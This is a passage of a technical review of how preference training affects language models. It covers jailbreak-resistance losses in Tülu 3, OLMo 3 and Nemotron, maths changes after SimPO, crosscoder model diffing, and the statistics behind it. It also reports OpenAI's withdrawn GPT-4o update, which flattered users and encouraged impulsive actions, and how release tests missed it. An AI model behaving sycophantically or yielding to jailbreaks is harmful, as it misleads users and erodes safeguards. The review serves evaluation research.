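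During DPO in Tülu 3, the XSTest score rose while the Do-Anything-Now score fell by 19 to 25 points, so a safety score without jailbreak tests could miss most of such a loss. Ivison and colleagues had earlier found that training on UltraFeedback left Tülu 2's safety score intact, but that score included XSTest and no jailbreak templates.

Among plain requests, most of the drop in refusals involved misinformation. The percentages imply that the 8B model answered about 13 more HarmBench requests after DPO than before, eight of them for misinformation. Its refusal rate for misinformation fell from 100% to 85.2% during DPO and to 79.6% after RLVR. It still refused every request for harassment or copyright violations.

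The cause of the jailbreak losses isn't known, but the preference labels are a more likely cause than a shortage of safety data. Movva and colleagues found that the Tülu 3 preference data tend to favour answers that fulfil requests breaking content guidelines. Safety data weren't scarce, as safety prompts made up about 12% of the SFT prompts and 15% of the pool for DPO.

During DPO, the 70B model's score on Do-Anything-Now fell further than the 8B model's, even though its score on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions such as word limits, rose by only 0.5 points, compared with 8.3 for the 8B model. This weakens another possible explanation for the drops, that a model that follows instructions more closely also follows the instructions in a jailbreak.

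The paper's comparison models include a similar case from another developer. NVIDIA made Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B by applying further preference training to Meta's finished Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 33.4 to 66.1, while the safety average fell from 76.5 to 69.0. The Do-Anything-Now score fell from 80.0 to 36.3, but the HarmBench and XSTest scores both rose. Without Do-Anything-Now, the safety averages would be nearly equal, at 75.8 for Meta's model and 75.6 for NVIDIA's.

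Even after its losses, Tülu 3 8B refused more jailbreaks on the Do-Anything-Now test than Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scoring 62.0 compared with 45.0.

### Whether the loss recurs in OLMo 3

The Allen Institute later published the same kind of record for its own pretrained models. The table shows the results from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) for the Instruct models after SFT, DPO and a final reinforcement learning stage.

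| Model | Safety | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 89.5 → 89.9 → 87.6 | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 |

The 32B model shows the same pattern as Tülu 3, with a large gain in chat and a 3.2-point drop in safety. The 7B model's safety average barely changed during DPO and fell only in the final stage.

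However, outside tests found a loss in the 7B model. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave each checkpoint 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate and 436 from SORRY-Bench. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answers were unsafe. SORRY-Bench's own judge separately counted how often the model fulfilled the request, and its figures were much higher.

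| Measure (%) | Instruct: SFT → DPO → final | Think: SFT → DPO → final |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, AILuminate | 4.8 → 8.9 → 9.8 | 13.8 → 18.2 → 15.3 |
| Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | 3.0 → 5.3 → 3.9 | 8.9 → 12.2 → 7.6 |
| Requests fulfilled, SORRY-Bench | 14.2 → 24.9 → 24.1 | 34.9 → 46.3 → 34.6 |

All six measurements got worse during DPO. In the Instruct branch, the rise in unsafe AILuminate answers is about four times its standard error if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. The rise on SORRY-Bench is less than twice its standard error, so it would be weak evidence by itself.

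These tests contain only harmful requests. If the developers' safety average also includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as Tülu 3's does, better scores for answering those could have hidden the loss. The losses are also small compared with the safety improvement from instruction tuning. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the SORRY-Bench requests, and *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) likewise found across several model families that most safety behaviour appears during instruction tuning.

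A loss during DPO therefore recurs, but most of the evidence comes from one institute whose recipes share data and methods. One later result is also evidence against this pattern. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) found that examples of compliance with harmless requests made OLMo 3.1 32B more willing to answer harmful ones after SFT, but not after DPO.

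The way OLMo 3's preference pairs were made doesn't readily explain the loss. Every pair for the Think models had a preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and a rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, the combination that Blank and colleagues linked to sycophancy. If training on such pairs teaches a model the ways Qwen3 32B differs from Qwen3 0.6B, it should have made the Think model safer. Latif and colleagues found that, with thinking switched on, Qwen3 0.6B gave unsafe answers 52.8% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the 8B version. They didn't test the 32B version, but its rate is probably closer to that of the 8B version.

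Yet the Think model became less safe. Perhaps the two Qwen models often agreed on which requests to refuse, so few pairs contrasted a refusal with a compliant response. Razin and colleagues saw refusals fall after training only on pairs in which both responses were refusals, and also after training only on pairs in which neither was. Counting the refusals among the chosen and the rejected responses in the OLMo 3 pairs would test this.

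The final stage is also hard to interpret because it combined RLVR with scoring by a language model. The language model scored answers to general chat prompts, which made up about 29% of the prompts for the Instruct models.

Ettinger and colleagues separated DPO from RLVR in one experiment on the 7B Think model by applying RLVR to both the SFT and the DPO checkpoints. DPO had lowered the IFEval score from 77.9 to 75.9. After RLVR, the model trained without DPO scored 82.8 and the model trained with it scored 82.3, so the earlier loss had almost disappeared. The results don't include safety. Running the safety tests on these four models would show how much of the final loss depends on DPO.

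Their trials of different DPO data also show that scores in a single category can change erratically. Removing the code prompts lowered a coding score from 68.5 to 65.9, but adding extra code prompts lowered it to 51.7. Removing the safety prompts, which have no obvious connection with coding, lowered it to 51.0. The published results for that trial don't include the effect on safety.

Preference training can also fail to change refusals. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), the record of a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes three attempts to teach refusal with DPO, none of which stopped the model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the training metrics were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The developers suggest that the dataset was too small to overcome the model's strong tendency to comply. Sixteen requests are too few to estimate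 a refusal rate precisely, but they are enough to show that the training metrics were misleading.

### Maths scores after SimPO

Researchers who release models to demonstrate a new method also leave useful records. Meng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 9B assistant with SimPO. The model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 51.1 to 72.4, and its Chatbot Arena rank improved from 36th to 25th. But they report that preference training lowered scores on GSM8K, a math benchmark.

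Lambert and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B before and after SimPO while deciding how to evaluate Tülu 3. They used several prompts for each test:

| Test | Worked examples in the prompt | Gemma 2 9B | After SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 79.5 | 79.3 |
| GSM8K | 1 | 84.2 | 87.0 |
| GSM8K | None | 86.7 | 87.6 |
| MATH | 4 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| MATH | 1 | 38.1 | 29.1 |
| MATH | None | 42.8 | 23.1 |

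In these tests, SimPO lowered the GSM8K score by no more than 0.2 points with any prompt, so the loss that Meng and colleagues report doesn't occur in every model. The MATH score fell by 9 to 20 points with the two prompts that gave the original model a reasonable score. The DeepMind Mathematics score barely changed, from 45.9 to 45.3, with a prompt that explained the answer format.

These results don't fit well with a general loss of mathematical ability. MATH problems are harder than GSM8K problems, so SimPO may have damaged only longer or more difficult reasoning. The answer format may also explain the results. Before SimPO, Gemma scored 1.6 with one MATH prompt and 42.8 with another, so much of its score depended on whether it wrote its answer in a form the scoring program could find. Lambert and colleagues found that a more flexible program could raise reported MATH scores by up to 10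 points. Reading a sample of the answers marked wrong would show how many were correct but badly formatted.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Developers of commercial assistants rarely publish intermediate checkpoints, so when something goes wrong, outsiders mostly depend on the developers' explanations. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) on the night of 27 April to reduce this behaviour, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

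OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives more detail. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

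This example uses invented numbers to show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 points below a plain one, while the thumbs signal scores it 1 point above. If the main signal has 70% of the weight and the thumbs signal 30%, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.16 points higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential tilt would cut the odds of flattery to about a seventh under the main signal alone. Under the combined signal, it would raise them about fivefold, even though the main signal still scores the flattering answer lower.

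OpenAI presents this explanation as an early assessment and says only that each change may have contributed. It also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Restoring the old version is good evidence that the update as a whole caused the behaviour, but it can't show which part was responsible. The May account gives no sycophancy scores and no results for a version trained without the thumbs signal, so the signal's contribution is unknown. The account also doesn't report any change in refusals.

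The thumbs signal also differs from the preference data in most of the experiments above because users rate single answers, as in the data for KTO, instead of choosing between two. The incident is therefore evidence about training on user approval in general, and only indirect evidence about DPO or SimPO.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem for several reasons:

- Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.
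- In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version, users seemed to like it. These tests rely on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and it decided to release the update because the users in the trial had responded well.

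The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on those ratings will flatter more and also score better in an A/B test that counts those ratings. The expert testers provided more independent evidence, but OpenAI gave it less weight.

After the incident, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems of personality, reliability or deception as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish known limitations with each update.

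These measures make it more likely that OpenAI will notice a similar problem before release, but they don't identify its cause. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and each of the main changes in this update had looked beneficial by itself. Separate tests can't reveal an effect that appears only in combination. To find the cause, OpenAI would need to repeat the update's training several times, leaving out a different change each time, and measure sycophancy in each version.

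## What changed inside Gemma 2 after SimPO and DPO

Behavioural tests can find only the kinds of change they measure, which is why OpenAI's release tests missed sycophancy. Model diffing, which compares the internal activity of two related models, might reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) used it to profile the capabilities of two versions of Gemma 2 9B released by Meng and colleagues, one trained with SimPO and the other with DPO.

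The main result is that safety concepts became 32.8% more prominent after SimPO and 9% less prominent after DPO. These percentages come from very small numbers of safety concepts: 18 in Google's original assistant, 19 in the SimPO version and 16 in the DPO version.

### Elo ratings with and without style control

The study begins with a puzzling pattern in ratings on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. In September 2025, the SimPO version was rated 1228, compared with 1208 for the original. With style control, which removes the estimated effect of length and formatting, the overall gain shrank from 20 points to 15, and a 10-point gain in maths became a 12-point loss.

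| Category | Elo gain after SimPO | Elo gain with style control |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 40 | 27 |
| German | 34 | 27 |
| Creative writing | 33 | 26 |
| Conversations with several turns | 27 | 20 |
| Hard prompts | 25 | 17 |
| Russian | 25 | 15 |
| English | 23 | 20 |
| Overall | 20 | 15 |
| Coding | 19 | 6 |
| Instruction following | 12 | 8 |
| Maths | 10 | −12 |

Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that the improvements may come largely from style. Controlling for style removes 13 of the 19 points gained in coding, which fits that explanation, but only a quarter of the overall gain. The remaining gain could still include effects of tone.

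These differences are all small. A lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of contests, and a deficit of 12 means winning about 48%. The paper gives no margins of error, so the maths result could be partly noise. Lambert and colleagues also measured a drop in this model's MATH scores, though its GSM8K scores hardly moved.

Ratings alone don't show why maths and creative writing moved in opposite directions, so Boughorbel and colleagues looked for an explanation in the concepts that each version of the model uses.

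### How a crosscoder works

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A crosscoder, a method developed at Anthropic, describes the activations of two models with one shared dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, which ideally corresponds to one concept. The method has four steps:

1. Both models read the same text, and the researchers record their activations at the same layer.
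2. An encoder reads the two sets of activations and gives each latent $j$ a single strength, $f_j(x)$, which is zero for most latents on any given text $x$.
3. Two decoders use these strengths to rebuild the activations of models A and B separately.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoders until the rebuilt activations are close to the real ones.

The rebuilt activations are

$$\tilde h^{A}(x) = b^{A} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{A}, \qquad \tilde h^{B}(x) = b^{B} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{B}$$

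Here $d_j^A$ and $d_j^B$ are latent $j$'s decoder vectors, which describe what it contributes to each model's activations, and $b^A$ and $b^B$ are constants. The strength $f_j(x)$ is the same for both models, so any difference between the models must appear in the decoder vectors. If only model B uses a concept, its vector for model A should shrink towards zero.

Researchers measure this with the relative norm difference:

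$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d_j^{B}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{A}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{A}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{B}\rVert)} + 1\right)$$

The double bars denote a vector's length. A value of 0 means only model A uses the latent, 1 means only model B does, and 0.5 means the two vectors are equally long. Researchers usually count a latent as specific to model B if the value is above 0.9, which means its vector for A is less than a fifth as long as its vector for B.

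### False differences between models

A vector can shrink to zero even when both models use the concept. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found this problem when they compared the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They traced it to the L1 penalty, the term that early crosscoders used to keep most latents inactive:

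$$\lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\,\big(\lVert d_j^{A}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{B}\rVert\big)$$

The penalty can create a false difference in two ways, one of which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. In an invented example, a latent has strength 1, and the concept's true contribution has size 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the pretrained model. For a contribution of size $a$, training sets the length $d$ to minimise $(a-d)^2 + \lambda d$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the best length is 0.8 for the chat model and zero for the pretrained one. The latent then looks specific to the chat model, although both models contain the concept.

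The other problem is latent decoupling, where the crosscoder may learn two latents that always fire together, one for each model, instead of one shared latent. The L1 penalty adds the two lengths, so it is the same in both cases and doesn't favor the shared latent. A single concept can therefore appear in the results as two, one removed by fine-tuning and one added.

Minder and colleagues detect both problems with a check called Latent Scaling. For each latent that appears specific to the chat model, they find the multiple $\beta$ of its contribution that best matches a target $y$:

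$$\min_{\beta}\; \sum_i \big\lVert \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i \big\rVert^2$$

They calculate $\beta$ for the pretrained model and for the chat model, then divide the first by the second. A ratio near 0 suggests that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 that both models share it. They do this for two targets:

- When $y$ is the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, a high ratio indicates complete shrinkage. The pretrained model contains the concept, but its decoder left it out. A genuine chat latent should score below 0.2.
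- When $y$ is the rebuilt activations, a high ratio indicates latent decoupling, because other latents are supplying the concept to the pretrained model. A genuine chat latent should score below 0.5.

Most of the 3,176 latents that had looked specific to the chat model failed this check. Minder and colleagues found similar problems in Llama 3 models and in a crosscoder that other researchers trained for *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper*.

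To fix this, they replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active latents in each batch of text, an average of 100 per token in their experiments, and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't directly penalize the length of the vectors, so it doesn't shrink weak ones away. It also discourages duplicates, because two latents for one concept take up two of the limited places. With BatchTopK, almost all the latents that looked specific to the chat model passed the check.

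Minder and colleagues also tested whether these latents affect what the model writes. They added the latents' contributions to the pretrained model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how much this narrowed the gap to the chat model's own token predictions. Of the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$, the top half closed 50% of the gap on the first few tokens of an answer, while the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the ranking by $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ did not predict how much of the gap the latents closed.

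Several of the genuine chat latents concern refusals. One activates on a question about building a bomb but not on a remark about disliking French people, and another does the reverse. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) artificially activated such latents while the chat model responded to "How do I make cheese?" The model refused, citing safety in one case and harmful stereotypes in another. This is strong evidence that these particular latents help cause refusals.

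### From latents to a capability profile

Boughorbel and colleagues used both BatchTopK and Latent Scaling, so these two problems are unlikely to explain much of their result. Their crosscoders covered layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and had 114,688 latents, with about 100 active at a time. The training text was 200 million tokens of web pages from FineWeb and real chatbot conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

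The first analysis compared the original assistant directly with its SimPO version. No latent passed the threshold for being specific to either model. Most values of $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ were between 0.3 and 0.6, so for most latents, the shorter of the two vectors was at least 60% as long as the other.

They then compared each assistant with the pretrained Gemma 2 9B instead, which gave a list of 113 latents for the original assistant and 92 for the SimPO version. The published profile compares these lists.

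Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, labelled the latents. For each latent, the model read the most strongly activating documents, wrote a short name and description, and rated its confidence. A second prompt was used to sort the descriptions into 30 categories, which form seven classes. The safety class, for example, has categories for harmful content, refusals, jailbreaks, sexual content, the protection of minors, and stereotypes.

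The table shows the percentage of each assistant's latents in each class. The figures in brackets are changes relative to the original, so a rise from 10% to 12% would appear as +20%.

| Class | Original | SimPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and content moderation | 16.07 | 21.35 (+32.8%) | 14.68 (−9%) |
| Linguistic capabilities | 6.25 | 8.99 (+43.8%) | 5.50 (−12%) |
| Information processing | 16.96 | 17.98 (+6.0%) | 14.68 (−13%) |
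| Format and structure | 10.71 | 11.24 (+4.9%) | 12.84 (+20%) |
| User interaction | 14.29 | 12.36 (−13.5%) | 18.35 (+28%) |
| Specialised capabilities | 28.57 | 23.60 (−17.4%) | 25.69 (−10%) |
| Error handling and quality control | 6.25 | 4.49 (−28.1%) | 8.26 (+32%) |

Some individual categories changed much more after SimPO. Instruction following rose by 151.7%, model self-reference (the model's descriptions of itself) fell by 44.1%, and hallucination detection fell by 68.5%.

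Boughorbel and colleagues conclude that SimPO strengthened safety and instruction following but may have weakened self-monitoring. They describe DPO as improving interaction and quality control, with less emphasis on safety. They also argue that these shifts are visible only through model diffing, not in benchmark scores.

### The counts behind the percentages

The paper does not give the number of latents in each class or any significance tests, so the counts and tests below were calculated for this report from its percentages.

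The total number of latents in each column can be worked out because each percentage must represent a whole number of latents. In the original assistant's column, 6.25% is 1/16 and 16.07% is 9/56. The smallest total that fits both is 112, which gives 7 and 18 latents and also fits every other percentage in the column. The SimPO column fits a total of 89, and the DPO column fits a total of 109.

The first two totals are slightly lower than the 113 and 92 latents the paper reports, perhaps because a few latents received no category. The original assistant's classes also add up to only 111, so one more latent is unaccounted for.

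A two-proportion test gives the probability, $p$, of a difference at least this large if the underlying proportions were the same. For safety after SimPO, the proportions are 18/112 and 19/89, and the pooled proportion is 37/201, or 0.184. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{0.213 - 0.161}{\sqrt{0.184 \times 0.816 \times \left(\frac{1}{112} + \frac{1}{89}\right)}} \approx 0.96$$

This gives $p = 0.34$, so a difference this large would not be unusual even if SimPO had no effect on the safety share. The table shows results for every class, with each $p$ comparing a trained version with the original.

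| Class | Original | SimPO | $p$ | DPO | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | 0.34 | 16 | 0.77 |
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | 0.46 | 6 | 0.81 |
| Information processing | 19 | 16 | 0.85 | 16 | 0.64 |
| Format and structure | 12 | 10 | 0.91 | 14 | 0.62 |
| User interaction | 16 | 11 | 0.69 | 20 | 0.41 |
| Specialised capabilities | 32 | 21 | 0.43 | 28 | 0.63 |
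| Error handling and quality control | 7 | 4 | 0.59 | 9 | 0.56 |
| Total, including unclassified | 112 | 89 | | 109 | |

No change in either version is close to significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. A chi-squared test of all seven classes together gives $p = 0.90$ for SimPO and 0.96 for DPO. The difference between the two methods isn't significant either, as comparing 19 safety latents out of 89 with 16 out of 109 gives $p = 0.22$.

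These results don't prove that the profiles are the same. The 95% confidence interval for SimPO's change in the safety share runs from a fall of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 16, so a large real increase is possible. With the same total number of latents, SimPO would have needed 25 safety latents for the rise to be statistically significant.

The test also assumes that the latents are independent samples, which is only roughly true. The lists probably share many concepts, which could make the test too cautious. But the test ignores variation between crosscoder training runs and between labelling attempts, which makes it too lenient. Training the same crosscoder several times on the same two models would show how much the counts vary by chance.

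Most of the 32.8% rise in the share of safety latents comes from the drop in total latents from 112 to 89. If the SimPO version had kept 18 safety latents, their share would still have risen by 25.8%. The paper also reports increases of 6.0% for information processing and 4.9% for format and structure, even though both classes lost latents, the first going from 19 to 16 and the second from 12 to 10.

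The shares contain some information that the counts lack. If every class had shrunk equally, the SimPO version would have had about 14 safety latents, but it had 19. The fall in the total is odd, though. Taken at face value, it means that SimPO training made the assistant less distinct from the pretrained model, but the fall could simply be due to variation between the two crosscoders.

The most dramatic percentages come from the smallest numbers:

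| Category | Original | SimPO | Published change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Template following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Factual verification | 2 | 3 | +88.8% |
| Sexual content filtering | 5 | 7 | +76.2% |
| Multilingual processing | 4 | 5 | +57.3% |
| Code generation | 7 | 4 | −28.1% |
| Structured output | 8 | 4 | −37.1% |
| Query classification | 10 | 5 | −37.1% |
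| Model self-reference | 9 | 4 | −44.1% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |

Fisher's exact test, which is more suitable for categories this small, gives $p = 0.41$ for instruction following and $p = 0.39$ for hallucination detection. None of the ten changes has a $p$ below 0.3, although they were chosen from 30 categories for being among the largest. If Claude had put two latents in different categories, the rise in instruction following would have almost disappeared.

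The interpretation also depends on which category is considered. The paper presents the loss of hallucination detection as a possible loss of self-monitoring, but factual verification, a similar skill, went from two latents to three. Instruction following belongs to the user interaction class, which shrank from 16 latents to 11.

The paper also interprets the 17.4% fall in specialised capabilities as a decline in code and maths, and links it to the arena ratings. But of the 11 latents lost in this class, five relate to self-reference and three to code. None of the 30 categories covers maths, so the profile doesn't explain the drop in the maths rating that prompted the study.

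### What a share of latents measures

Even with much larger counts, the share of latents related to a concept would not show how strongly a model uses it, because the share doesn't measure how often each latent fires or how much it affects the answer. For example, a model with five refusal latents that each fire on one rare kind of request may refuse far less often than a model with a single refusal latent that fires on every harmful request.

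The category names also imply more than the labelling could establish. Claude saw the texts that activate a latent, but not how strengthening or weakening the latent changes the model's answers. A latent that responds to requests for explicit stories might equally help the model refuse them or write them, so "sexual content detection" would be a safer name than "sexual content filtering".

The arena votes in earlier sections tended to reward compliance with requests for sexual fiction. A model that learned to comply more often would still need to detect such requests, so an increase from five latents to seven is compatible with more refusals, fewer refusals or no change.

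An experiment like the cheese one could settle such questions. Researchers could suppress each of the SimPO version's safety latents in turn and measure whether the model refuses fewer harmful requests. Boughorbel and colleagues mention that crosscoders allow this kind of intervention, but they report no such test. They acknowledge that their analysis can't establish whether the differences in latents cause differences in performance.

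They also report no refusal, attack success or over-refusal rates for any of the three assistants. The 32.8% figure is a change in a share of labelled concepts, not a 32.8% improvement in safety.

### Why the direct comparison found no distinct latents

Only comparing the original assistant with its SimPO version isolates SimPO's effect. The published profile was instead made by comparing two long lists of changes from the pretrained model to find the last stage's small contribution.

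Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that SimPO changes a narrow range of behaviour, adjusting preferences about what to write without creating new concepts. This is plausible, since Meng and colleagues trained the model in about 100 minutes on eight GPUs and found that SimPO generally kept models close to their starting point. But if SimPO created no new concepts, the model can't have acquired new safety concepts. The differences between the two lists would then mostly reflect noise in the crosscoders and labels, which would undermine the profile.

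The crosscoder may also have missed real differences. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary Anthropic note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, explains that a shared latent is about twice as useful as one specific to a single model, because it helps to reconstruct the activations of both. When space in the dictionary is limited, training therefore favours shared latents.

They tested this explanation on artificial data with known features. When the dictionary had far more latents than there were true features, the model-specific latents behaved normally. When it had less spare capacity, they fired more often than shared ones. In real models they fired roughly ten times as often, and many responded to unrelated topics. These experiments used the L1 penalty, but Dumas and colleagues argue that BatchTopK crosscoders also favour shared latents.

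This bias could hide most of what changed between two nearly identical assistants. In a poster on their study, Boughorbel and colleagues name BatchTopK as a possible reason for the weak result. They also examined only one layer, so they could have missed changes elsewhere in the model.

Another possibility is that SimPO changed when the model uses existing concepts. For example, a refusal latent might respond to fewer requests after training, without any new latent appearing. Minder and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now responds to different text. A short round of preference training may produce just this kind of change in existing concepts.

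Dumas and colleagues use a more sensitive method: they train a sparse autoencoder on the difference between two models' activations. For the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, it closed 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. The part of the activations that the crosscoder missed also closed about 60% of the gap by itself, so the crosscoder had left out a lot that matters for behaviour. Applying the autoencoder method directly to the original Gemma assistant and its SimPO version would be a better test of what SimPO changed.

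### How the SimPO and DPO versions behave

Although the direct comparison found no distinct latents, SimPO clearly changed the model's answers. The *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card* (Meng, Xia and Chen) gives results for all three assistants, including on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical requests.

| Measure | Original | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for length (%) | 51.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 |
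| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, uncorrected (%) | 38.1 | 65.4 | 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 answer length | 1,571 | 2,016 | 1,833 |
| Arena-Hard win rate (%) | 40.8 | 58.9 | 59.1 |
| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 87.4 | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| GSM8K answer length | 395 | 392 | 341 |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 72.7 | 72.2 | 72.2 |

The DPO and SimPO versions perform very similarly on these tests. Both do much better than the original in chat and have about the same accuracy on maths and knowledge questions. Their uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates differ by half a point. After the length correction, SimPO leads by 4.6 points, mainly because the DPO version's answers are longer.

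The latent profiles suggest a much bigger contrast, with user interaction and error handling growing after DPO and shrinking after SimPO. These tests are too general to rule out such a contrast, but they give no evidence that the two methods changed the model in opposite ways.

The arena ratings allow a rough check on some of the SimPO categories. Instruction following tied for the largest rise in latents, but its rating increased by only 8 points with style control, about half the overall gain. Code generation lost three of its seven latents, yet the coding rating rose by 6 points. The larger rating gains in German and Chinese fit the rise in linguistic capabilities, although that rise was a single latent. The model card includes no test of hallucination, so the fall in that category from four latents to one can't be checked in the same way.

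The published safety results seem to cover only the original assistant. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on the models, gives the assistant's average toxicity as 8.25 on RealToxicityPrompts and 39.30 on ToxiGen. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, from the industry group MLCommons, rates Gemma 2 9B "Very Good", the same grade as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the group's AILuminate benchmark of responses to users with malicious or vulnerable intent. Neither source covers the SimPO or DPO version, and the model card lists no safety results.

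The training data don't settle the question either. Meng and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback, had Gemma write several answers to each one and used a reward model called ArmoRM to choose the best and worst. Training on UltraFeedback pairs barely changed the safety score of Tülu 2 13B, but Lu and colleagues found that small OLMo 2 models refused much less often after DPO on such pairs. Both experiments used answers from other models and different labels, so neither result can be used to predict what happened to Gemma.

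Anyone can download all three assistants and test them on the same harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The jailbreaks would be especially important, because when NVIDIA further trained a finished Llama assistant, the model became much weaker against them while its other safety scores improved. A count of safety latents would not reveal a similar pattern in Gemma, since the model could still recognise harmful requests that it no longer refused.

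## Other ways to list what preference training changed

Counting labelled latents revealed little about how SimPO changed Gemma. Researchers can detect different kinds of change by scoring a model's answers by category, testing what information its activations contain, or having another language model compare its answers before and after training.

### Six methods on three small models

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three released assistants (SmolLM3 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B) with each of six methods (PPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO, GRPO and KTO). All the training data came from versions of UltraFeedback.

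They tested the results on MT-Bench, a set of questions in eight categories, and GPT-5.4-mini scored the answers out of 10. The table shows some of the scores.

| Category | SmolLM3 before | SmolLM3 after DPO | SmolLM3 after PPO | Llama before | Llama after ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 7.30 | 7.10 | 7.55 | 8.25 | 2.75 |
| Reasoning | 5.35 | 5.80 | 6.35 | 6.30 | 3.10 |
| Coding | 4.75 | 4.10 | 3.75 | 4.80 | 1.45 |
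| Science and engineering | 4.95 | 5.30 | 5.05 | 5.35 | 2.80 |
| Extracting information | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.95 | 7.15 | 2.20 |
| Humanities | 4.10 | 3.95 | 4.30 | 5.70 | 1.30 |
| Writing | 3.80 | 2.90 | 3.70 | 6.70 | 1.70 |
| Roleplay | 3.95 | 3.75 | 3.85 | 6.40 | 1.65 |
| Average | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.94 | 6.33 | 2.12 |

DPO barely changed SmolLM3's average, but its writing score fell by 0.90 and its reasoning score rose by 0.45. These changes could easily be noise. The paper reports 80 turns per model, or about ten per category. If single scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the difference between two averages of ten has a standard error of about 1.1. Using the same questions for both models reduces this error somewhat, but probably not enough to make a drop of 0.90 convincing. Qwen's writing score rose slightly after DPO, from 7.35 to 7.50.

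Even a pattern across several methods can be due to chance. Five of the six methods lowered SmolLM3's coding score, by between 0.65 and 1.05 points, but all five comparisons use the same starting score of 4.75, which comes from only a few questions. If the original model scored high by chance, every method would seem to damage coding.

Llama's collapse after ORPO is far too large to be noise. Qwen's average also fell after ORPO, from 7.35 to 5.41, while SmolLM3's fell only to 4.70. The learning rate was ten times higher for ORPO than for DPO, which may partly explain these drops. The results therefore show that this ORPO run damaged Llama, but they don't establish that ORPO generally does.

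MT-Bench has no safety category, so a model could start answering every harmful request without lowering its score. Lu and colleagues saw refusals fall sharply after DPO on UltraFeedback, and the same could have happened to any of these 18 models.

### What a linear probe measures

Sinha and colleagues also looked for traces of the raters' preferences inside each model. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Here it estimates which of two answers the raters preferred:

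$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h_w - h_l)\big)$$

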